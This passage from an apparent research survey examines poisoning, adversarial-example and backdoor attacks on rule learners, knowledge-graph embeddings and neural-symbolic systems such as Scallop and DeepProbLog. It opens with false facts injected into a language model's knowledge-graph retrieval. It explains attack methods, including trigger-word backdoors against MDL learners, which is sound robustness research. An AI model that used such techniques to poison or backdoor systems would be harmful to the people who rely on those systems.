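Similar attacks now target language models that look up facts in a knowledge graph before answering. *RAG Safety* (2025) describes an attack that adds the false facts needed to complete a chain from the subject of a question to a wrong answer. The attack substantially degraded four such systems, although a language model may sometimes ignore a false fact that contradicts what it learned in training.

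### Readable rules as a guide for the attacker

Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022), in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, needed only the training data for their attack, whereas the symmetry attack required full knowledge of the embedding model. They ran AnyBURL on the training data for 100 seconds, then looked for the most confident rule that predicted each target. For example, the graph contained the facts that the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro was born in Tokyo and that Tokyo is in Japan. From these, a rule with a confidence of 0.76 predicted that Sawashiro is Japanese. The attacker deletes one of the two facts, hoping that the neural model relied on it too. Once AnyBURL has learned the rules, choosing a fact takes about 0.05 seconds.

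The test used 100 targets that the model had ranked first, and deleted one fact for each. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank after retraining, averaged over five runs.

| Data set | Model | Nothing deleted | Random deletion | Best attack with full access | Attack using AnyBURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.981 | 0.890 | 0.272 | 0.278 |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.992 | 0.916 | 0.237 | 0.244 |
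| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.814 | 0.817 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.817 | 0.822 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.777 | 0.775 |

The rules were therefore almost as useful to the attacker as complete access to the model. On FB15k-237, however, neither helped much, and retraining the model caused most of the drop from 1. This may be because other facts supported the same predictions. For example, the graph also recorded that Sawashiro lives in Tokyo and is a Japanese voice actor, and other rules could infer her nationality from those facts. On WN18RR, many targets depended on a single symmetry rule, for example that "break" is a related form of "breakable" if "breakable" is a related form of "break", so deleting one fact removed most of the evidence for a target. An attacker could have guessed that rule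 without a learner, so the result is a clear but fairly simple case of readable rules helping someone attack a neural model. Keeping the rules secret would not have prevented the attack, since the attacker learned them from the data.

Betz and colleagues also found that part of the apparent damage in earlier work came from how it was scored. They examined the method that Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues used in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, a separate paper from the one on logical patterns. The score fell from 1.0 to 0.756 before the model was retrained on the altered data, and only to 0.619 afterward. In the experiments on logical patterns, the comparison with random false facts partly protects against this kind of error.

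### Attacks on the rule learners themselves

In the closest work to a direct test, Zhao and colleagues attacked seven models, including two rule learners, NCRL and RNNLogic, which both use neural networks to help find or score their rules. The attacker doesn't know which facts the model will have to predict and tries to reduce its overall performance.

To choose facts to delete, the attacker learns rules with NCRL and looks for facts that the most confident rules support. To choose false facts to add, the attacker takes low-confidence rules, replaces one condition in each with a relation that often occurs with the original one, and adds conclusions of the corrupted rules to the graph. The table shows how often the correct answer was in the top ten when the attacker added or deleted facts equal to 10% of the training data.

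| Learner | Data set | No attack | Random facts added | Chosen facts added | Random facts deleted | Chosen facts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCRL | WN18RR | 60.9% | 53.0% | 43.7% | 63.1% | 61.1% |
| NCRL | FB15k-237 | 54.1% | 49.9% | 49.2% | 54.0% | 48.4% |
| RNNLogic | WN18RR | 52.5% | 50.0% | 42.7% | 46.6% | 36.3% |
| RNNLogic | FB15k-237 | 48.5% | 47.9% | 47.5% | 45.3% | 38.1% |

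On WN18RR, deliberately chosen false facts did much more damage than random ones. They reduced the two rule learners' scores by 28% and 19%, compared with at most 13% for the other five models. On FB15k-237, there was little difference between the two kinds of false facts.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to NCRL, because NCRL was also used to help choose the facts. When the facts were chosen with RNNLogic instead, NCRL's score on WN18RR fell to 48.0%, still lower than its score with random facts. The results don't show how a purely symbolic learner such as AnyBURL would be affected, because these learners are partly neural, and NCRL's confidence values come from a network rather than from counting cases.

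### Random errors and chosen errors

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) argued that traditional inductive logic programming can't learn the intended rule if any examples have wrong labels. Cropper and Dumančić call this a common misconception. Most systems accept some errors, but the claim is true of strict systems, which have to fit every example. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) shows that one mislabelled example can force a strict system to add an extra rule to cover it.

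*Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024) presents MaxSynth, a system that searches for the program with the lowest sum of size and training errors. Size is the number of literals (conclusions and conditions) in all the rules. This method works well against scattered errors, but an attacker can exploit it.

Suppose such a system learns what makes an email legitimate, and an attacker adds three spam emails labeled "legitimate". If they have nothing unusual in common, the system would need a separate rule for each. Even the shortest useful rule has two literals and would remove only one error, so accepting the errors gives a lower total of literals and errors. Now suppose all three contain an odd word that appears in no other email, but otherwise look like ordinary spam. The single rule "an email with this word is legitimate" adds two literals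 and removes three errors. The total falls by one, so the best program now contains a backdoor. Three emails are enough whether the training data contain a thousand honest emails or a million, because the total depends on the number of errors, not their share of the data.

*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) measures a program's length in bits instead. A condition takes more bits if its relation accounts for a smaller share of the background facts. A relation with 4 of 16 facts takes two bits, while one with 3 of 100,000 would take about 15. A rare trigger would therefore take more bits, and the attacker might need more examples. Sharma and colleagues tested their method with noise in 10% to 50% of the examples and found no significant difference from MaxSynth's measure. But they assigned the noisy labels at random, so about half of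 those examples would have kept their correct label, and the mislabelled ones shared no planted feature.

Background facts can be wrong as well as labels, and an attacker can corrupt them by adding false facts to a knowledge graph. Cropper and Dumančić note that most systems assume the background facts are perfect. Some newer systems can give a fact a degree of truth between 0 and 1, which helps with ambiguous data but doesn't identify a false fact that an attacker has entered as certain.

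Published attacks on inductive logic programming itself are hard to find, so its robustness to deliberate poisoning is largely untested and can't be assumed. Given how confidence and program size are calculated, some of these attacks would probably take little effort, but experiments would be needed to establish how often they succeed on real data.

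## Image classifiers that use symbols, under altered inputs

Researchers have rarely attacked learners of logic programs, but they have tested several image classifiers that use symbols. The boldest claim is the title of a 2021 paper by Ibarra-Vazquez, Olague and colleagues, *Brain Programming is Immune to Adversarial Attacks*.

Brain programming starts with random image-processing programs and improves them by imitating evolution. In *A Deep Genetic Programming based Methodology for Art Media Classification* (Olague, Ibarra-Vázquez and colleagues, 2020), each program is a set of 4 to 12 formulas. Some formulas turn the image's colour channels into maps that highlight colour, orientation, shape or intensity. After these maps are blurred and rescaled, the remaining formulas filter them for features of the object. A support vector machine then classifies the image from the highest values in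 the maps. More accurate programs are more likely to be chosen as parents, and mixing and mutating their formulas produces the next generation. A person can read the formulas, but the support vector machine uses learned numerical weights, so the classifier is only partly symbolic.

The task was to recognise types of artwork, such as paintings, engravings and sculptures. Ibarra-Vazquez and colleagues compared brain programming with four neural networks and an older method based on hand-designed features, using three attacks:

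- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases a network's error. Brain programming's predictions changed by less than 2%.
- An adversarial patch is a conspicuous pattern placed on the image. Four of the seven categories did not change, and the other three changed by 1%.
- A search for 10,000 pixels to alter had no effect on four categories and caused errors of at most 4% in the others.

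The neural networks did much worse. However, the FGSM images and the patches were computed against neural networks and then transferred to the symbolic model. Olague and colleagues had used the same design in 2020, computing FGSM images on the network AlexNet to study transfer. Only the pixel search appears to have targeted the symbolic model itself. That search failed, but it had to choose a position and a colour for each altered pixel, which meant setting tens of thousands of numbers, so it may have missed a harmful combination.

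### How a transferred attack can miss

A transferred attack can be much weaker than one computed against the classifier being tested. Suppose a linear classifier adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +1 or −1. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which moves the score by 10,000ε. The attacker then tries the same altered image on a second classifier, whose weights have unrelated signs. About half of the shifts raise its score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by about 100ε. An attack computed against the second classifier would also move its score by 10,000ε, so the transferred attack makes it look about a hundred times as robust as it is.

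Models trained for the same task tend to rely on some of the same features, so an attack on one neural network often works on others. Brain programming extracts its features in a very different way, which may be why attacks made against AlexNet barely affected it.

### Thermometer encoding

A model can withstand an attack aimed directly at it and still not be robust. In 2018, Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding, which converts each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros before it enters the network. With ten levels, 0.33 becomes 1110000000 and 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit indicates whether the brightness exceeds a threshold, much like a test in a decision tree.

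Raising the brightness from 0.66 to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the network, like a tree, has no useful gradient. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls gradients "shattered" when a defence makes them incorrect or non-existent. In the original tests, a network with thermometer encoding was 50% accurate on the CIFAR-10 photographs when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.031, or about 8 steps on the 0–255 scale.

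*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that most of this robustness was illusory. The attack runs the image through the real encoding to get the network's output. To work out how to change the pixels, it replaces each step in the encoding with a gradual ramp, which has a gradient. The ramp only approximates the step, but its gradient still gives a useful direction for changing the pixels.

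Against this attack, thermometer encoding alone gave no measurable improvement over an ordinary network. Training on adversarial examples gave 50% accuracy at the same budget, and adding thermometer encoding to that training made the network less robust.

The same trick works against many other defences. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the attacker only needs a smooth approximation of the troublesome step. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) bypasses thermometer encoding differently, by computing the attack on four substitute networks. The attack can work well when transferred to the target if the substitutes are close enough to it.

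An adaptive attack is designed against a specific defence, and no one has yet tested brain programming with one. Blurring an image, adding maps together and applying a support vector machine all have usable gradients, and an attacker could approximate any formulas that don't. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that brain programming resists attacks computed on other models. *Adversarial Attacks Assessment of Salient Object Detection Via Symbolic Learning* reports similar robustness when brain programming picks out the main object in an image.

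### Passing probabilities to logic

In a neural-symbolic system, a neural network recognises concepts in the image, such as digits, and a logic program draws a conclusion from them. The network usually can't identify a concept with certainty, so it gives the program a probability for each possibility.

Suppose the program has to add two handwritten digits, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. The network gives these probabilities:

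| Digit | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The digits can total 2 in three ways. For each, the program multiplies the probabilities of the two digits: 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for 0 + 2, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for 1 + 1, and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for 2 + 0. These add up to 0.39, the probability of a total of 2. A total of 3 has a probability of 0.33, and the other totals are less likely, so the program answers 2.

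A proof is one way of reaching an answer. The number of proofs grows quickly with the number of digits, so some systems use only the *k* most likely proofs for each answer. With *k* = 1, the score for a total of 2 would be 0.30.

These calculations consist of multiplication and addition, so they have gradients. Training can therefore use an error in the total to adjust how the network reads each digit, even if nobody has labelled the digits. An attacker can follow the same gradients back to the pixels, so the logic does not prevent a gradient attack on the network.

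### One misread digit can spoil another

Logic can also rule out combinations of concepts that can't occur together. *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2020) shows how this can spread the errors caused by an attack. In its example, two images each contain a digit from 1 to 4, and a constraint requires the digits to add up to 5. The true digits are 1 and 4.

The network gives the first image a 90% probability of being a 1 and a 10% probability of being a 2. The second image is so unclear that all four digits are almost equally likely, with 4 very slightly ahead. The constraint helps by ruling out every pair with a nonzero probability except (1, 4), which has a joint probability of about 0.226, and (2, 3), which has about 0.025. The system therefore gives (1, 4) a final probability of about 90%.

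Now an attacker alters the first image so that the network gives it a 90% probability of being a 2. Without the constraint, the system would answer (2, 4), with only the first digit wrong. With the constraint, it must choose a pair that adds up to 5, and it picks (2, 3) with about 90% confidence. Both digits are wrong, even though the attacker changed only one image and the constraint is true.

The outcome depends on how clear the second image is. If the network gave it a 97% probability of being a 4 and 1% for each other digit, the joint probability would be 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097 for (1, 4) and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for (2, 3). The constraint would then correct the attacked digit. But the attacker could overcome this by raising the wrong digit's probability further. If the network gave the first image a 99.9% probability of being a 2 and 0.1% of being a 1, the system would again choose (2, 3),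 with about 91% confidence.

Teso concludes that making one network robust is not enough, because an error in any network can affect the others' answers. He also warns that an attacker who knows the constraints might be able to target a concept indirectly, by altering a different input. His argument rests on a small example, so it doesn't establish how often constraints do more harm than good.

### Contradictions as a warning

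The network's top predictions, 2 and 4, don't add up to 5, which suggests that something is wrong. Teso's system hides this mismatch by choosing the nearest valid pair. A system could refuse to answer instead.

*Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that assigns several labels to each image and checks them against rules such as "every cat is an animal". If the network gives "cat" a score of 0.9 and "animal" a score of 0.2, the penalty is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The classifier adds up the penalties for all the rules, weighted by importance, and rejects the image if the total exceeds a threshold. Melacci and colleagues set this threshold to reject about 10% of genuine images in the validation data.

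An attacker could satisfy "every cat is an animal" by suppressing both labels, because the rule holds whenever its condition is false. The rules therefore also require at least one label from the main classes, and breaking this requirement carries ten times the usual penalty.

The tests used photographs of animals, general photographs from CIFAR-100, and pictures with labels for objects and their parts. In the black-box setting, the attacker trained a substitute network and did not know the rules. Rejection greatly improved the results on the animal images but helped less on CIFAR-100, where the rules only link each class to a broader category. The classifier often gave an attacked CIFAR-100 image a wrong class and the category that matched that wrong class, so its output broke no rule.

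Melacci and colleagues counted every rejected adversarial image as correctly classified, so their scoring favours rejection. An operator would still have to decide what to do with those images and the genuine ones the system rejects.

They also tested a white-box attacker who knew the rules. This attacker adds the penalty to the loss that the attack minimises, to find an image that is misclassified without breaking the rules. Accuracy fell much further than in the black-box tests, and rejection helped only a little. Such an attack always succeeds if it can change the image enough. On the animal images, though, the attacker needed larger changes to fool classifiers trained with the rules than to fool those trained without them.

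In black-box tests on the animal images, a fuller set of rules caught more attacks, but there was no clear trend against the white-box attacker. Rejection still helped after Melacci and colleagues corrupted four rules or added four false ones, because the correct rules partly compensated for the errors.

### Rules that guide training

Training can also use rules to encourage a network to rely on meaningful features. *NeuroShield* (Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) does this with 43 classes of German traffic signs. Its network predicts a sign's class and, separately, attributes such as its shape, colour and icon. A stop sign should be red and octagonal, for example, so training penalises the network for predicting "stop" without also predicting those attributes.

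To calculate the penalty, the method multiplies the probabilities of the expected attributes, divides by the probability of the class, caps the result at 1 and takes the negative logarithm. Suppose the class "stop" has a probability of 0.9, and its attributes "octagonal" and "red" have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If all attributes have equal weight, the ratio is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8 and the penalty is 0.22. If the probability of "octagonal" falls to 0.2, the ratio drops to 0.18 and the penalty rises to 1.73.

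The tests used FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack that takes many small gradient steps instead of one large one. Both could change each pixel by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| Rules only | 97.9% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
| Ordinary and FGSM images | 96.4% | 46.7% | 34.1% |
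| Ordinary and FGSM images, with rules | 98.2% | 63.1% | 42.7% |
| Ordinary and PGD images | 7.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |
| Ordinary and PGD images, with rules | 98.5% | 65.8% | 56.0% |

The rules alone made the network less accurate under PGD attacks, and they helped only when combined with training on attacked images. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues suggest that an attack may disturb the attributes while leaving the predicted class unchanged, and that the rules penalise this during training.

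It is uncertain how much the rules help. The network trained on PGD images without rules was only 7% accurate on unaltered images but about 40% accurate on attacked ones. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a competent attack should never raise accuracy. This baseline must have a problem in its training or its evaluation, so the 16-point gain over it means little. The comparison with FGSM training is more credible, and in it the rules added about nine points under PGD.

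The same experiments also show that testing with a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues trained a version with rules on FGSM images that had much larger changes. It was 74% accurate under FGSM but only 25% under the stronger PGD attack, no better than ordinary training.

### Scallop against neural networks

The broadest direct comparison is by Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. They used Scallop, which connects neural networks to the logic programming language Datalog and calculates with the *k* most likely proofs. For each task, they trained a purely neural model and a Scallop model that processed the input with the same kind of network. In the digit tasks, for example, a program for addition or counting replaced the neural model's last layers.

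The attacker had white-box access, including to the program, and used PGD. On digits and photographs, the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 and took 100 steps. On the Pathfinder task, in which a model decides whether a path connects two dots, the limit was the same but the attack took only ten steps. On leaves, an attack with that limit would have defeated the models completely, so Richards and colleagues reduced it to 0.007. For speech they used 0.001.

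They report the fraction of its original accuracy that each model lost, which can be used to calculate its accuracy under attack. The table gives Scallop's results for *k* = 3.

| Task | Neural, no attack | Neural, attacked | Scallop, no attack | Scallop, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two digits | 98.4% | 90.5% | 98.6% | 94.2% |
| Add three digits | 97.5% | 79.9% | 97.8% | 91.3% |
| Add five digits | 28.3% | 0.3% | 96.3% | 86.3% |
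| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 66.9% | 98.1% | 89.3% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% | 2.2% | 71.3% | 4.1% |
| Leaves | 86.3% | 34.5% | 81.8% | 24.1% |
| Pathfinder | 72.6% | 20.8% | 73.4% | 0.7% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 29.0% | 84.8% | 11.1% |

Scallop did much better than the neural model on arithmetic and counting. The gap was largest on adding five digits, but that result is the least informative because the neural model never learned the task. There are 46 possible totals, and some are rare. Five random digits add up to 0 only once in 100,000 times. Counting 3s and 4s is a fairer test because both models were about 98% accurate without an attack. Under attack, Scallop's accuracy fell to 89% and the neural model's to 67%.

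The addition results suggest why. Under attack, Scallop kept 95.5% of its accuracy with two digits, 93.4% with three and 89.6% with five. These figures almost exactly match what we would expect if each attacked digit independently had a 98% chance of still being read correctly. The program added the digits correctly but apparently did nothing to protect them from the attack. The neural model had to learn addition as well, which gave the attacker something else to exploit.

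Scallop's advantage on arithmetic was even larger when training data were scarce. With 5% of the data, it was 91.7% accurate at adding three digits and lost 11.5% of that accuracy under attack. The neural model was only 17.8% accurate before the attack. With 25% of the data, the neural model reached 93.1% accuracy but lost a third of that under attack, while Scallop lost 8%.

The logic didn't help when recognising the concepts was the hard part. For the photographs, Scallop's network predicted 11 concepts, such as "has wings" and "is a mammal", and its program used them to choose among ten classes. The attack ruined both models' accuracy, so only a weaker attack could show which was more robust.

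The choice of concepts probably made attacks easier. Richards and colleagues used as few concepts as they could while still telling the classes apart, so many pairs of classes differ in only one. A cat differs from a dog only by its retractable claws, and a deer from a horse only by its antlers. An automobile becomes an airplane if it gains wings, a truck if it gains a trailer, and a ship if it loses its wheels. An attacker can therefore change the answer by changing one concept. If every pair of classes differed in several concepts, a single misread concept might be easier to detect or correct, although one small change to an image might still alter several concepts.

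On the leaf and speech tasks, the Scallop models were clearly less robust than the neural ones. The leaf program identified species from visible features (shape, margin and texture), so hard-to-see concepts don't fully explain the result. In the speech task, the network had to identify up to six speech sounds before the program could choose one of 13 words. Raising *k*, the number of proofs considered, to 15 improved accuracy on unaltered recordings slightly, to 87.7%, but the attack still removed about 85% of that accuracy. Across the tasks, *k* had little effect on robustness.

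The experiments also included non-adversarial distortions such as fog, rotation and blur. In the counting task with five digits, these reduced the neural model's accuracy by 28% and Scallop's by about 14%. The two models differed little on photographs and leaves. As with deliberate attacks, Scallop's advantage depends on whether its program performs a calculation that the network would otherwise have to learn.

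### Right answers from wrong concepts

Scallop's worst result was on Pathfinder. For each image of 32 by 32 pixels, the network estimates the probability that each pixel contains a dot and that each pair of neighbouring pixels is connected. There are 1,024 possible dots and 1,984 possible connections. The program then checks whether a chain of connections joins two dots. The training data include only the final answer, not the locations of the dots and connections.

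Richards and colleagues plotted the facts that the network passed to the program and found that they did not correspond to the image. The network drew the same path in the same place for every image and switched a single dot on or off to control the program's answer. The program made valid inferences from these false facts, and the final answer was right 73% of the time, slightly more often than the neural model's.

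A reasoning shortcut occurs when a system learns to reach the right conclusion from the wrong concepts. Shortcuts are possible whenever different concepts lead to the same answer. Suppose a network reads the positions of two switches, a program reports whether they differ, and the network learns only from whether the report is correct. If the network reads every "on" as "off" and every "off" as "on", the report will still always be correct. The error appears only if another rule uses the position of a single switch.

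The Scallop models for Pathfinder lost 97% to 99% of their accuracy under attack, compared with 71% for the neural model. This is probably because the whole answer depended on one dot, so the attacker only had to change that dot's probability. But this is a single task. Richards and colleagues also didn't compare the models that used the shortcut with a Scallop model that had learned the right concepts, so they couldn't separate the effect of the shortcut from that of the program.

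Readability helped here because a plot of the dots and connections exposed the problem immediately, whereas accuracy alone would have slightly favoured the Scallop model. Richards and colleagues suggest rewarding the network for giving different concepts for different images, or restricting its design. Labelling some of the dots and connections should also help, since the labels would contradict the invented ones.

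### Proving that small changes are harmless

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues for writing neural-symbolic programs that come with proofs of properties such as robustness. A verifier can certify an answer by finding bounds on the network's probabilities and then carrying them through the logic. Suppose it proves that no permitted change to the input can lower the probability of the first digit being 1 below 0.8, or that of the second being 2 below 0.9. The program's probability for a total of 3 is then at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Since this is more than half, no other total can be more probable, and the answer is certified.

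The guarantee weakens as the number of concepts grows. If each digit's correct reading has a probability of at least 0.9, the bound for a sum of five digits is 0.9^5, or 59%. For seven digits it is 48%, which is below half, so this method can't certify the sum even if no attack exists. A more precise method could also calculate the maximum probability of each rival total.

Checking the logic is easier than finding tight limits for the network, at least when there are few proofs. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues note that certified defences take a lot of computation and are hard to apply to large models and complex data.

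It is also difficult to state what the proof should cover, because a rule such as "if there is a stop sign, the car brakes" has no simple translation into pixels. In 2022, Xie, Kersting and Neider proposed using a second network, called a specification network, to define conditions such as "there is a stop sign", according to a summary by Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues. A solver that handles both logic and arithmetic then checks whether the rule can fail. However, the proof depends on the specification network's accuracy. If that network fails to detect an altered stop sign, the rule doesn't apply to the image, and the car can drive on without violating the proved rule.

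A robustness proof for the final answer doesn't rule out a reasoning shortcut either. The network that swaps "on" and "off" could be certified against every small change to the picture and still report the wrong position for both switches. The verifier would need a separate specification of what each concept means to exclude this error.

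## DeepProbLog: planted triggers and what the logic blocks

The attacks on neural-symbolic systems so far altered an image at the time of use. An attacker who can poison the training data can instead teach the network to misread any image that carries a chosen trigger. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a logic program stops such a backdoor. It compared ordinary neural networks with DeepProbLog, a neural-symbolic system in which a network supplies probabilities to a program written in the logic language ProbLog. The same trigger could work on nearly every image or on none, depending on which wrong answer the attacker wanted.

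### What the attacker could change

The attacker acts as a dishonest data supplier, who adds a trigger to 10% of the training images and changes the labels of those examples. The victim then trains the model in the usual way. The attacker doesn't know the network's design and can't change the logic program. Three of the four tasks also have a clean input, which the attacker can't change either:

- **Addition:** The model receives an image of a handwritten digit and a clean digit from 0 to 9, and gives their sum.
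- **Multiplication:** The inputs are the same, but the model gives the product.
- **Clothing:** The model names the item in a photograph, given the type of a clean item. The program only accepts answers that suit the same season as the clean item and cover a different part of the body.
- **Driving:** The network estimates 21 yes/no concepts from a traffic scene, such as whether there is an obstacle. The program then decides whether the car should go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. There is no clean input.

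For each task, Corallo and colleagues trained a DeepProbLog model and a neural model with the same image encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. The neural model has a learned layer in place of DeepProbLog's program, so any difference in robustness should come from the logic.

The experiments used four kinds of trigger. BadNet puts a small patch in a fixed position, WaNet bends the whole image slightly, FTrojan changes a few of the image's frequency components, and ReFool blends in a faint reflection of another picture. Each test used five random seeds. In most tests, the poisoned models were about as accurate on clean images as the unpoisoned models.

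### Reachability

Suppose the attacker wants every triggered image to produce the sum 9, and labels the poisoned examples accordingly. If the clean digit is 0, the network must read the triggered image as a 9 to match the label. If the clean digit is 1, it must read an 8, and so on. But the network receives only the triggered image, so it can't adjust its reading to the clean digit. The best it can do is read all triggered images as the same digit. If that digit is 4, the sum is 9 only when the clean digit is 5, about one time in ten.

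The neural model has no such difficulty. Its last layer can learn to output 9 whenever the trigger is present, whatever the clean digit.

Corallo and colleagues generalise this argument with a measure they call reachability. It is the largest share of clean inputs for which one fixed concept lets the program derive the attacker's target:

R(t) = max over z of Pr[K(z, c) = t].

Here t is the target, z is the concept that the trigger makes the network report, c is the clean input, and K(z, c) is the program's answer. If all clean digits are equally common, multiplication gives these values:

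| Target product | Best digit for the attacker | Clean digits that then give the target | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all ten | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 24 | 3, 4, 6 or 8 | one (8, 6, 4 or 3) | 10% |
| 81 | 9 | 9 | 10% |
| 13 | none | none | 0% |

Training can't make the system output 13, because no two single digits multiply to 13 and its probability is therefore zero however the network reads the image. Corallo and colleagues attribute the result to 13 being prime, but 7 is also prime and has a reachability of 10%, because a 7 multiplied by a clean 1 gives 7.

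In the driving task, all the concepts come from the image the attacker controls, so reachability is 100% if any combination of concepts leads to the target and 0% otherwise.

Reachability depends only on the program and on how often each clean input occurs, so a designer can calculate it without training a model or running an attack.

### Sums and products

The table shows how often three of the triggers produced the attacker's target.

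| Task and target | Neural, BadNet | DeepProbLog, BadNet | Neural, WaNet | DeepProbLog, WaNet | Neural, ReFool | DeepProbLog, ReFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 0 | 99.9% | 7.9% | 87.1% | 1.0% | 88.2% | 4.6% |
| Sum of 9 | 99.8% | 9.8% | 86.3% | 9.9% | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Sum of 13 | 99.9% | 10.1% | 84.0% | 8.2% | 89.4% | 9.4% |
| Product of 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 95.0% | 96.3% | 92.7% | 91.3% |
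| Product of 24 | 80.7% | 10.0% | 80.3% | 6.7% | 89.6% | 8.8% |
| Product of 13 | 59.9% | 0% | 89.0% | 0% | 89.4% | 0% |

On the addition task, no attack on DeepProbLog succeeded more than 10.1% of the time, whereas the neural model produced the sum the attacker chose up to 99.9% of the time. On the multiplication task, the logic completely blocked the attack when the attacker chose 13, but it gave no protection when the attacker chose 0, because the network only had to classify every triggered image as a 0.

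Some results varied widely between runs. The neural model's average of 59.9% for a product of 13 has a standard deviation of 48.9 points, as we would expect if the backdoor worked almost perfectly in three runs and failed in the other two.

FTrojan is missing from the table because it failed against both models on arithmetic, so its failure against DeepProbLog can't be credited to the logic. Even on plain digit recognition, FTrojan's success rate averaged 60% and varied widely between runs.

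Corallo and colleagues' definition of these success rates excludes inputs whose correct answer is already the target, but the published figures appear to include them. For a target product of 0, for example, a breakdown by clean digit lists 1,033 inputs with a clean digit of 0, all of which have 0 as their correct answer. This explains why the failed FTrojan attack still scores 19.0% for that target, since about 19% of all pairs of digits contain a 0.

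Similarly, a tenth of all pairs add up to 9, so a model with no backdoor would score about 10% for that target, the same as DeepProbLog did under attack. The overall rate therefore can't show whether the trigger had any effect. Without an effect, the rate would be about 10% for every clean digit, but it ranged from 0.3% to 30.3%, so the trigger did change how the network classified the images.

### A blocked target is not a correct answer

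DeepProbLog can give wrong answers even when the attack's success rate is low. When the target was a sum of 0, it answered 0 for 96.6% of triggered images paired with a clean digit of 0, so the network must have read nearly all of those images as 0. The network doesn't receive the clean digit, so it presumably read the other triggered images as 0 too. With a clean digit of 5, the program would then answer 5 whatever the triggered image showed.

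About a tenth of the images really were zeros, so by this calculation roughly 87% of the sums were wrong. The attack counts as successful on only about 10% of them, because the rest did not match the wrong answer the attacker chose.

Corallo and colleagues measured this kind of damage directly with untargeted attacks, which succeed if they change a correct answer to any wrong one. The attacker changed the label of each poisoned example to the next value, so a sum of 8 became 9. The table shows how often the trigger then caused an error.

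| Task | Neural, BadNet | DeepProbLog, BadNet | Neural, WaNet | DeepProbLog, WaNet | Neural, ReFool | DeepProbLog, ReFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 98.4% | 92.6% | 55.6% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Multiplication | 79.8% | 51.6% | 83.3% | 0.6% | 91.2% | 12.7% |
| Clothing | 99.7% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 73.8% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Driving | 94.6% | 95.7% | 44.1% | 42.9% | 83.2% | 81.5% |

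The logic helped moderately on the clothing task and hardly at all on the driving task. On the addition task, WaNet was much more effective against DeepProbLog than against the neural model, although the neural model's results varied a lot between runs.

The logic program may have made this backdoor easier to learn. Raising the triggered digit by one raises the sum by one, whatever the clean digit is. DeepProbLog's network therefore only had to classify each triggered digit as the next one up, and Corallo and colleagues found that its answers shifted by one. The neural model had to learn the shift separately for different sums.

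Multiplication is different because changing the triggered digit rarely raises the product by exactly one. If the triggered image shows a 3 and the clean digit is 4, the product is 12, and no digit multiplied by 4 gives 13. The new labels are consistent with the program only when the clean digit is 1. Corallo and colleagues attribute DeepProbLog's robustness here to the large number of possible answers, which they say makes it harder to learn changes that satisfy the logic. Under either explanation, the protection depends on the attacker's choice of labels. An attacker who knew the program could calculate each poisoned label as if the triggered digit were one higher, and every label would then be consistent with the program unless the digit was already 9.

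### Clothing and driving

In the clothing task, BadNet succeeded against the neural model at least 99.4% of the time for all four targets. Against DeepProbLog, it succeeded 81.6% of the time for bags, 81.5% for trousers, 58.8% for T-shirts and 56.7% for ankle boots. The order largely reflects how many clean items each target goes with. A bag goes with everything except another bag, while a T-shirt goes only with trousers, sandals, sneakers and bags.

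For T-shirts, the attack worked at least 99.7% of the time when the clean item was one of those four, but the rules blocked it every time with any other clean item.

Suppose the network gives a triggered photograph a 98% probability of being a T-shirt, 1.5% of being trousers and 0.5% of being a bag, and the clean item is a coat. The program rules out the T-shirt because a T-shirt and a coat both cover the upper body. It then rescales the remaining probabilities and answers "trousers" with 75% confidence, although the network gave trousers only 1.5%. This blocks the attacker's intended label, but the answer may well be wrong.

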